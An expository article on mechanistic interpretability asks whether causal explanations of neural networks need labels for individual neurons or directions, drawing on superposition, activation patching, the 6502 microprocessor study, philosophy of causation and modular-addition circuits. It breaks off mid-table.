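# Does a causal explanation of a neural network require knowing what each neuron or direction means?

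## Neurons, directions and what it means to interpret them

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a long list of numbers, called its weights. An automatic training process, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the outputs are good. Anyone with access to the network can record every value it computes and still not know why it gave one answer rather than another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by looking for the internal parts that produce a behaviour, changing them, and observing how the output changes.

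Researchers disagree about what a complete explanation of a neural network must contain. Some hold that understanding a network requires knowing what each part represents, such as that one neuron detects French and another detects closing brackets. Others think researchers can trace cause and effect in a network without knowing this. Understanding the disagreement requires some idea of what the parts are.

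### How a transformer computes

Most large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer takes a text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts the next token. Each token starts out as a vector, which is just an ordered list of numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, present everything after that as a running sum. If h is the vector at one token position, each layer of the network does this:

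h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each of the two steps reads the current vector and adds something to it, without overwriting what is there. This running vector, called the residual stream, is the only channel through which one layer affects the next. At the end, the model multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher score means a higher probability.

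The attention step moves information between positions using many attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes how well that position matches itself and every earlier position, turns these matches into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions. In "Anna lost her keys because she", one head might carry information about Anna to the position of "she".

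The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately and contains the neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. The simplest such function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed vector by that activation and adds the result to the residual stream. So one set of weights determines when a neuron fires and another determines what it adds, and the two need not relate to the same thing.

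A direction is a weighted combination of neurons or other coordinates, such as 0.6 times neuron 12 plus 0.8 times neuron 90. A single neuron is the special case with all the weight on one unit. Whether individual coordinates deserve attention depends on where in the network they are. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could rotate a space like the residual stream, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have the same model with different coordinates. The individual coordinates of such a space mean nothing in particular. The same rotation would change the model in the middle of an MLP layer, because the activation function there acts on each neuron separately. This makes neurons more likely to align during training with features, the properties of the input that the network represents, though often they don't.

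### Changing a value by hand

Observing a unit on many inputs yields only correlations. To test whether the unit affects the output, researchers overwrite its value partway through a run and let the rest of the network compute from the new value. The crudest method is ablation, which sets the unit to zero or to its average over many inputs. If a neuron's value is near 5 on every input, later layers may depend on it as a constant, in which case setting it to zero will disrupt behaviour unrelated to the one being studied. Setting it to its average preserves the constant and removes only the variation.

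Activation patching copies in a value from another run of the same model. Take the prompts "The plural of mouse is" and "The plural of house is". A researcher can copy one activation from the mouse run into the house run. If the answer changes to "mice", that activation was sufficient to bring the behaviour back. The name for this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) is denoising. Copying the other way, from the house run into the mouse run, is noising, and it tests whether the original value was necessary. The two can disagree. If two attention heads both carry the information about the mouse, corrupting either one may change nothing, although either one alone would be enough to restore the answer. (Part of the literature says "interchange intervention" for the same operation, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes to treat the two terms as synonyms.)

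Neither operation requires a label. The researcher needs only a location and a number to put there. The researcher also chooses the contrast, and pairing "mouse" with "house" determines in advance which difference the experiment can trace. An intervention can be causal and still tell us almost nothing. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) note in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that if one replaces a layer's entire output with its value on a different input, the model behaves exactly as if it had received that input. This happens because all the information the model uses from the input has to pass through that layer.

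### Three things people call a unit's meaning

Three researchers could give the same neuron different labels because they study it in different ways. Suppose it is neuron 40 in layer 3 of a model that writes fiction. The first researcher collects the passages on which the neuron is most active, finds a closing quotation mark in every one, and labels it "end of quoted speech". The second multiplies the vector that the neuron writes by the unembedding to see which tokens' logits it directly raises. These tokens are "said", "asked" and "replied", so he labels it "speech verbs". The third ablates the neuron. The model still writes "said" in the right places, because a dozen other neurons promote the same words, but in conversations between two characters it starts giving lines to the wrong speaker. An attention head in layer 7 was using the neuron's output to keep count of turns, so the third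 researcher labels the neuron "whose turn it is".

All of these labels are correct. They describe what makes the neuron fire, what it adds to the output, and its role in a computation. An explanation of the misattributed lines needs the role, which nobody could have worked out from the other two. Someone who says that we must know what a neuron means could have any of the three in mind.

This neuron is made up, but the mismatch occurs in real models. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that fires on sentences about competition in business and finance, but pushes the model towards talk of war when amplified. Together, these findings suggest trade wars and bidding wars, which neither suggests alone. They also measured how common the problem is, using neurons and learned features from four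 language models. They tested whether sentences written to fit a label activated the unit, and whether a judge, given the label and three texts, could pick the one the model had written with that unit turned up. Labels based on activating passages, the usual kind, generally did better on the first test and worse on the second than labels based on the unit's effect on output, often by a wide margin (up to 15 to 30 percentage points). Labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best.

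*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives a simple measure of when the first two senses coincide, which is the fraction of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that the feature also promotes.

We can know both what triggers a neuron and what it promotes and still not know its role. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B that write mostly into directions with little effect on the unembedding's output, so their direct contribution to the model's predictions is very small. They change the predictions through layer normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size just before the unembedding. When a neuron makes the vector longer in one of these directions, the rescaling shrinks the components that do affect the output. The scores move closer together and the model becomes less confident. A later study, *Transformers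 Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), examined versions of GPT-2 without this normalisation. The same neurons were still there, with the same unusually large weights, but they could no longer affect the output in this way. A neuron's role therefore depends on the network around it and can't be found by inspecting the neuron alone.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Even in the first sense of meaning, what makes a neuron fire, many neurons are hard to label because they are polysemantic (they respond to several seemingly unrelated things). For example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

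The most influential account of why such neurons exist is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, in directions that are not quite perpendicular. For example, three features, A, B and C, can be stored in two dimensions as arrows of length 1, with 120 degrees between each pair. A combination of features is stored as the sum of their arrows. Each feature is read back by measuring how far the sum extends along its arrow, then applying a ReLU. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so each active feature adds −0.5 to the readings of the other two before the ReLU.

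| Active, at strength 1 | Raw readings of A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the interference is all negative, so the ReLU removes it and the reading is exact. With two active, each reads at half its true strength. A better decoder could recover the true strengths, since no other combination of at most two features produces the same sum. With all three active, the arrows cancel, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no decoder can then distinguish this case from one in which no feature is active.

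Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1 percent of the inputs that activate any feature activate more than one. If each is active on half of inputs, that share rises to more than half.

Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks on this kind of task and found that the networks adopted such arrangements without anyone designing them. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network that saw dense features kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90 percent it stored all five, as a pentagon. For three equally important and equally sparse features, the triangle above is the best arrangement. Larger spaces are much roomier than the plane: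 the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the interference between any two features can be far smaller than 0.5. (It can still add up when many are active at once.)

Superposition guarantees polysemantic neurons. In the triangle, if the first coordinate lies along A, its value is A − B/2 − C/2, and the second coordinate mixes B and C. If these coordinates were neurons, each would respond to more than one feature, and no rotation could give all three features a neuron of their own. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) makes explicit, and people often confuse the two. A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition in at least three ways.

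The features may be perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neurons. Shi and colleagues give a simple example in which two features on two axes are rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though there are as many dimensions as features, and rotating back separates them completely. This kind of arrangement could be useful to a network. To multiply x by y, it can use the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, with some neurons that respond to x + y and others that respond to x − y. A researcher who varies x and y one at a time would find a neuron that fires when either is large, and might dismiss it as an incoherent mixture.

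Alternatively, the features may not be directions. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that a language model encodes some features in the length of a vector, regardless of its direction. If a moderate activation stands for one thing and a high activation for another, the neuron looks polysemantic even if no directions overlap.

The third possibility is that there are no features in any useful sense. Suppose a network has memorised eight unrelated facts and stores them under the binary codes 000 to 111, using three neurons that are either on or off. Each neuron fires for four facts that have nothing in common. Every code could be counted as a feature, but a label for an individual neuron could only list the four facts it fires for.

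Training can also favour mixed neurons directly. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in just one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to divide its probability among three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires in two situations, the model can always narrow the choice to two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. Sometimes the apparent mixture is partly a result of how neurons are measured. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that most neurons that fire for both senses of "bank" encode the word form, and that standard metrics wrongly count them as evidence of superposition.

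Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as an unestablished hypothesis, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of their results from toy models would carry over to real networks. How a network encodes features affects how researchers can label them. If the features are merely rotated relative to the neurons, a change of coordinates yields units that can be named. If they are in superposition, labeling them requires a dictionary with more entries than there are neurons. If the network uses arbitrary codes, no dictionary of general properties will help much.

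### Why labels looked necessary, and why they may not be

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues gave an argument that made it seem necessary to label each part of a network. They held that one understands a network by "understanding the function of each component, and how they interact". Their model had 512 neurons in its only MLP layer. Even if each neuron could only be on or off, there would be 2^512 possible patterns, a number with 155 digits and far too many to study one by one. But studying 512 parts is manageable if each makes sense on its own.

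Since the neurons did not make sense on their own, Bricken and colleagues replaced them with directions, which they found by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder. They still wanted each unit to be interpretable. In a good set of features, they wrote, we can interpret when each feature is active and what its downstream effects are, the two interpretations fit together, and the features jointly account for much of what the layer does. This requires the first two senses of meaning to agree, and the war feature suggests that a simple label may not capture both. They also acknowledged an exception. Earlier work had analysed a one-layer transformer without an MLP by rewriting its equations so that some of the hidden values dropped out and therefore needed no labels. Bricken and colleagues regarded this as a special case that does not extend to models with an MLP layer.

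On the opposing view, the unit of explanation is a choice. Mueller and colleagues define an explanation as a causal graph whose nodes can be whole layers, attention heads, neurons, directions or larger subspaces, and they compare what each is good for. Layers are few and easy to search but too coarse to show how a computation works. Neurons are already part of the model and can all be listed, but they are hard to interpret. Directions are easier to interpret, but finding them requires extra training, which may pick up something the original model doesn't use. On this account, human-readable units matter more to someone who starts without a hypothesis and wants to learn how a model does a task than to someone who is testing a hypothesis or only wants to know where to edit the model.

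On this view, a causal explanation still labels some parts of the network, but it doesn't have to label every part. A hypothesis such as "the model keeps track of whose turn it is" names a variable, and an experiment that ties that variable to part of the network gives that part a label. A map of important locations with no labels at all would show where a computation happens, but not how it works.

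A defender of labels can fairly reply that the parts nobody examined may do something unexpected on inputs nobody tried. How much this should worry us depends on how complete the explanation has to be, and people set very different standards for that. Mueller and colleagues remark that, at one extreme, the entire computation is a trivially complete explanation of itself.

Whether a causal explanation needs labels depends on which units would be labelled and how much of the model's behaviour the explanation must cover. An explanation of why the hypothetical fiction-writing model attributes dialogue to the wrong character needs one variable, the current speaker, and evidence of where the model stores it. It doesn't need labels for the dozen neurons that promote "said". An explanation of every word the model writes would have to include those neurons, though it might still be able to treat all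 twelve as one part.

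## A microprocessor with every part known: what counts as a causal explanation

Methods for explaining neural networks are hard to judge because nobody knows the right explanation in advance. But engineers know how a microprocessor works, because people designed it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied the standard methods of brain research to a well-known chip and checked whether the results came close to the textbook explanation.

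The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Another team had photographed it under a microscope and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. The reconstruction was accurate enough that a simulation of the chip could run the original games. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor at every moment and alter any of them, just as researchers can with the neurons of an artificial network.

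### The Donkey Kong transistor

They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of the chip. Then they damaged one transistor at a time, by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first frame. The damage made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. For 200 it stopped two games, and for 186 it stopped just one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

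Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding binary digits, that any program might use. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to infer from this pattern that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor. Someone who found the same pattern in a brain might make a similar inference about one of its parts.

The label is accurate about the experiment, though, because forcing that transistor on makes Donkey Kong fail while the other two games start. But it doesn't describe what the transistor does. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a transistor helps an adder carry from the fourth binary digit to the fifth, and that forcing it on makes the adder carry every time. Then 8 + 8 still comes to 16, because it needs the carry, but 1 + 2 comes to 19. A game that computes 1 + 2 while starting up may crash, and a game that computes only 8 + 8 is fine. If the same transistor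 is forced off, the adder never carries, so 1 + 2 comes to 3 but 8 + 8 comes to 0, and the other game crashes. A researcher would therefore name the transistor after one game or the other depending on whether they had forced it on or off. From the label "carries from the fourth digit to the fifth", they could predict both results, and also what will happen in a game nobody has tried.

Jonas and Kording also got misleading labels from recordings. A few transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although the researchers knew from the chip's design that these transistors had no direct connection with brightness. They also summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns, each a weighted combination of many transistors and so roughly comparable to a direction in a neural network. Some of the patterns matched real signals, including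 the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Those patterns could be labelled correctly, but the labels revealed very little about how the chip computes.

In the textbook explanation, by contrast, the processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded instruction might connect two registers (small stores that hold one number each) to an adder, which sums their contents. This explanation identifies modules and describes how the output of each depends on its input. It mostly omits individual transistors, although an engineer can explain the adder in terms of logic gates, and the gates in terms of transistors.

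The study shows problems with particular ways of using interventions, but it is little evidence against interventions in general. Checking whether the first frame appeared is a very coarse test. Jonas and Kording say that they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, and that anyone who knew processors contain adders could have looked for one. Neural networks are harder in one respect, because engineers divided the 6502 into modules on purpose, while training may not divide a network in a way that people would recognise.

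### A complete account that nobody can use

With the wiring diagram and the simulator, we can find out what would happen if any transistor changed by changing it in the simulation and running it. We can do the same with a neural network, given its weights and a computer to run it on. This is a complete causal account in which no neuron or direction has a label, so in a trivial sense a causal explanation doesn't require knowing what each one means.

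Few people are satisfied with this. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that such an account doesn't tell us how a network distinguishes a cat from a dog. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, imagine writing out a language model as one gigantic mathematical function, and judge that this would be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. They use the term "re-description fallacy" for the belief that saying a model multiplies matrices or predicts the next token can settle questions about its causal organisation.

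The disagreement is about a shorter account that a person can use. Shortness alone isn't enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. Philosophers of science have developed several standards for what else an explanation needs, which differ in how much labelling they require.

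### What would change if this changed

The philosopher James Woodward holds that C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability, a view called interventionism. The intervention must be surgical, meaning that it can affect E only through C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with a barometer. Low air pressure moves the dial and also brings a storm, so the dial's movement and the storm are correlated, but turning the dial by hand doesn't change the weather.

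On this view, an explanation is good to the extent that it answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. It also holds only over a certain range of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a spring, which pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, until it is stretched too far and breaks. "This transistor is necessary for Donkey Kong" is a true causal claim, but its range is very narrow, covering one kind of damage and three programs.

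Interventionism doesn't require labels for neurons or directions. A cause only has to be something that can take at least two values, such as the activation of neuron 40. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) objects that this is too permissive. If better explanations answer more what-if questions, the most detailed explanation should always be the best. For a neural network, that would be the full list of weights. Franklin-Hall also considers whether a further requirement, proportionality, can answer the objection.

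### Describing the cause at the right grain

Proportionality requires the description of a cause to be neither too specific nor too general. In the standard example, from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck at red things and only red things. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. The proportional description of the cause is that the target was red. "Scarlet" is too specific, since she would have pecked at any other shade of red, and "coloured" is too general, since she would have ignored a green target.

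Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* gives a test for this. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. Sophie would still have pecked at a red target that wasn't scarlet, so redness screens off scarletness. She would not have pecked at a coloured target that wasn't red, so being coloured doesn't screen off redness, and redness passes the test against both the more specific property and the more general one.

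Yablo treats proportionality as a condition that a true causal claim must meet, which seems too strict. *Proportionality* (2021), on The Brains Blog, describes Shapiro and Sober's example of a quantity Y that equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. It would be odd to deny that X being 3 caused Y to be 6 just because X being 22 would have had the same effect. Woodward treats proportionality as a matter of degree. On his account, the claim that uses "coloured" is false because it asserts a dependence that doesn't exist, while the claim that uses "scarlet" is true but leaves out dependences it should have included.

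This gives a reason to treat the dozen "said" neurons of the invented fiction-writing model as one part. If the model writes "said" whenever their combined push is large enough, a claim about the exact activation of one of them is too specific, like the claim about scarlet. The combined push is the better cause to cite, and a formula with no English name could describe it. So proportionality requires a well-chosen variable, and it counts against describing every part separately when many settings of the parts have the same effect.

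Well-chosen variables of this kind may not exist for a neural network. They do for a gas, where temperature and pressure make most facts about individual molecules irrelevant to its large-scale behaviour. Lillicrap and Kording think comparing brains to gases is misleading, because gas molecules are interchangeable while each brain cell may be unique. The same worry applies to neurons in an artificial network. Franklin-Hall doubts the principle itself, arguing that it favours explanations that are either still too low-level or so general that they are nearly empty. Interpretability researchers can easily make the second mistake. For example, "The model answered correctly because its activations encoded the right answer" holds at a very general level but explains almost nothing.

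### Parts, activities and levels

Biologists usually explain a phenomenon by describing its mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) defines a mechanism minimally as parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for some phenomenon. The phenomenon determines which parts belong to the mechanism. The mechanism by which a language model closes brackets can leave out most of the model, if the omitted parts don't matter to that task.

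Mechanistic explanation requires the most labels of all these standards, because it has to specify what each part does. The labels describe roles, such as "carries to the fifth digit", and a part may be as large as a register. Philosophers disagree about how much finer the detail must be. Carl Craver, a leading philosopher of mechanisms, regards a famous model of how nerve cells fire as only a sketch, because it describes channels in the cell membrane opening and closing but doesn't specify the molecular machinery that moves them. Others reply that leaving detail out can improve an explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons to omit detail.

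The neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. For the adder in the chip they look like this:

| Level | What it describes | The adder |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | The problem being solved, and why | It finds the sum of two numbers, because programs need sums |
| Algorithmic | The representations and the steps | It works through binary digits from the right and carries when needed |
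| Implementation | The physical parts that carry out the steps | Particular transistors and wires |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that we know essentially everything about a neural network's implementation, which is matrix multiplication on known hardware. We don't know its algorithm. An explanation at the computational level needs no labels for internal parts, but one at the algorithmic level needs labels for the quantities that the algorithm stores and uses, such as "the carry". Connecting the algorithm to the implementation then requires finding where the network keeps those quantities, which may be in a whole group of neurons that have no individual labels.

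### Standards written for neural networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations of neural networks that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, not the software around it that picks words or calls tools. An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist, not convenient fictions. A causal-mechanistic explanation traces a chain from input to output without unexplained gaps. An explanation is falsifiable if some result could show that it is wrong.

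This doesn't require anyone to label neurons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect that the relevant variables usually won't be neurons, and that researchers will have to posit and discover them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles. But most published explanations of large models would have trouble meeting the requirement that an explanation have no gaps.

They also adopt three conditions, from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. First, the activations must carry information about the property. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it makes performance worse. Third, it must be possible to make the model misrepresent the property by patching in activations from an input that has it. The chip's brightness-tracking transistors met only the first condition. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing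 block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out from the ripples what word the letters spelled, but this wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, go further and list the steps between an experimental result and a claim about a mechanism. In their account, researchers should treat the choice of unit (a neuron, a learned feature, a circuit) as a hypothesis that could turn out wrong. They should also separate information that is present from information that the model uses, as Harding's conditions do, and causal relevance from causal role. The Donkey Kong transistor is a clear example of the last distinction, because the lesion showed that the transistor was relevant to the game but didn't establish the role implied by its label.

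We could know the role of every part and still not know how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on mice that were preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the planning area in one half of the brain, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced the area in both halves, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Either half can therefore keep the plan going and restore it in the other, which researchers could not have learned by silencing only one half.

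Their last step is to look for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and models. They cite findings that a circuit's overall algorithm can persist while the components that implement it change. They also cite findings that separately trained sparse autoencoders can learn different individual features even when the larger spaces these features occupy match. If this is right, many labels for individual units describe only one copy of a network, and an explanation that gives only the algorithm's steps will apply more widely.

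### Explaining the training instead

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a compact explanation of a capable network exists. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. People have long tried to distil Go into books, largely without success, and any short list of rules leaves out much that would improve a player's game. A network that recognises objects or uses language is more like Go, because it has learned a great many particular facts, such as that clowns and children often hold balloons. No general principle implies these facts, so a summary can't replace them.

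A programmer can define an object-recognition network in under 100 lines of code, which specify its architecture, its training objective and the learning rule that adjusts its weights. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that, for now, the best way to understand such networks is through these three things.

The recipe does explain something causally. If we change the objective, training will produce a network that behaves differently, and we can establish this without labeling any internal unit. But the recipe explains the effects of changes to training, not why a finished model gave a wrong answer. Two networks made from the same recipe with different random starting weights can make different mistakes, and we can't tell from the recipe which network will make which. Millière and Buckner also argue that a language model's architecture, objective and size are not enough to explain how well it performs.

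The argument from incompressibility is strongest against explanations of everything a network can do. A model might close brackets in a simple way even though its knowledge of balloons is complex. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may yet find a compact language for describing trained networks. They propose a severe test for such a language, which is that people should be able to use it to write a powerful network without training. An explanation of a single behaviour can be useful long before anyone passes that test.

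### Three grades of completeness

It helps to sort the standards of completeness that people set into three grades, by what an explanation lets someone predict or guarantee.

1. Predicting behaviour on a stated set of inputs. The explanation says what the network will output on, for example, a thousand prompts of a certain form. A lookup table could pass this test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement between outputs behavioural faithfulness, and distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, for which the intermediate steps must also match.

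2. Predicting the effect of interventions. The explanation says what will happen if someone changes particular internal values in particular ways. "Donkey Kong transistor" manages this for one kind of damage in three programs, and "carries to the fifth digit" for two kinds of damage in any program. (Causal abstraction is a formal version of this test.)

3. Bounding behaviour on all inputs. The explanation supports a guarantee, such as that the error never exceeds a certain size. For an adder that takes two eight-bit numbers, one can simply try all 65,536 pairs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^47 prompts of just ten tokens, so a guarantee for a language model needs an argument from the network's structure, and some researchers measure explanations by the proofs they make possible.

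An explanation can score higher on accuracy without giving more insight. If a network's last operation limits every output to between 0 and 1, we can prove, without knowing anything about the rest of the network, that it will never output 2. We can also predict both its behaviour and the effects of interventions perfectly from the weights alone, by running the network each time. An explanation therefore has to be short enough to use as well as accurate.

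Each grade also needs a tolerance for error. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a neural network at a given scale of precision. An account that is correct for 95 percent of prompts may be enough for an engineer deciding which layer to edit, but someone who has to rule out a failure that occurs once in a million prompts also needs to understand the remaining 5 percent.

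## Modular addition: neurons explained as a group

A complete explanation is most likely to be possible for a network that does only one small task. The usual example is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. If a meeting starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours, it ends at 1, because a dial with 12 positions starts again after 12. For a dial with p positions, the network receives two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and must output the remainder after dividing a + b by p.

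### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, chose p = 113 and trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of the training pairs right but kept failing on the rest. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it began to answer nearly all of the remaining pairs correctly. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

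Inside the trained network, they found that each number a sits on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called the frequency. The network stores the position as two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). It uses five such circles at once, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with k = 14, consecutive numbers are about 45 degrees apart. Adding b to a then means turning by a further wb, and the coordinates of the new position follow from a school identity (with a similar one for the sine):

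cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

The score, or logit, for each possible answer c is a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies w. All five cosines equal 1 when c is correct. With only one frequency, some wrong answer would always score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer. Five frequencies separate the answers much better. For example, if c is one too high, the five cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. With equal weights they add up to about −2, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

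This formula accounts for 95 percent of the variance in the network's logits, and interventions also support it. The output weights use almost nothing from the 512 neurons except ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues kept only those ten directions, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell by half. When they removed the ten and kept everything else, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

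The ten directions also helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the logits at successive points in training and measured the loss on the training pairs. This loss began to rise after about 1,400 rounds, so the network had already started to rely on rotation, although its loss on unseen pairs didn't drop until after 9,400. That later drop came as training removed the memorised answers. Barez and colleagues still treat grokking as the most complete demonstration of this way of tracking what a network learns.

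None of this explained how the MLP layer computes cos(w(a + b)). Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 neurons each closely follow a formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency, and replacing the real activations with the formulas raised the loss by only 3 percent. They could describe the layer's inputs and outputs, but a ReLU can't multiply two numbers, and they didn't show how hundreds of ReLUs together produce this output.

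### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the rotation method the clock algorithm and showed that some networks use a different one. The clock algorithm needs products such as cos(wa)cos(wb). Attention can supply them because it multiplies information from one position in the input by a weight that can depend on another position. They trained networks on p = 59 with the attention weights fixed at a constant, so attention could not supply these products. These networks averaged the two numbers' points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

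On a 12-hour dial, take the pairs that add up to 1. The midpoints of 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all lie in the direction of half past twelve. The midpoints of 9 and 4, 8 and 5, and 7 and 6 lie in exactly the opposite direction. All six are on one line through the centre, and each possible sum has its own line. The network therefore only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. For one frequency, the logits of the two algorithms are:

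Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It makes the pizza algorithm weak when a and b are nearly opposite each other. On the 12-hour dial, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but both midpoints are at the centre. Several circles help because numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another. One pizza network answered 32.8 percent of pairs correctly with a single circle and 91.4 percent with three. On isolated circles, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the network's logits, and the clock formula explained about 75 percent.

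Many networks use neither algorithm. Of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained successfully, only about 34 percent arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or twisted curves, which remained largely unexplained.

In a pizza network, the midpoint arrives at the MLP layer at the angle w(a + b)/2, and the layer has to double that angle. Zhong and colleagues ran every possible input and confirmed that it does. They also gave a small circuit that would double the angle approximately, using the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is within 0.17 of cos 2t, but trained networks contained something more complicated.

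### How the neurons double an angle

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out what that was. Their main network has p = 59, constant attention, 512 neurons and four key frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22). A neuron's input weights, plotted against the numbers from 0 to 58, form a nearly pure cosine wave. Its output weights form another wave, almost always of the same frequency. So each neuron has a main frequency and a phase φ, the angle by which its input wave is shifted. The phase of its output wave is almost exactly 2φ.

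Leave aside the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is the same for all neurons of one frequency. A neuron with phase φ then adds this to the logit of c:

ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ)

The ReLU part is the neuron's activation, which depends on the question. The other part is its output weight for c, which never changes. The logit is the sum of these products over all the neurons. If the phases cover the whole circle, we can treat each product as the height of a thin rectangle, and the sum approximates the area under a curve. That area has an exact value:

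∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π

The right-hand side is the wave the network needs. Yip and colleagues therefore describe the MLP layer as performing numerical integration.

We can check this by hand for a + b = 0 and c = 0, where the exact area is 0.667. With eight neurons whose phases are 45 degrees apart, only the one at phase 0 contributes. The two beside it are active, but their output weights for c = 0 are zero, and the other five are silent. The estimate is 1 × 2π/8, or 0.785. Sixteen neurons give this:

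| Phase | Activation | Output weight for c = 0 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 22.5° and −22.5° | 0.924 | 0.707 | 0.653 each |
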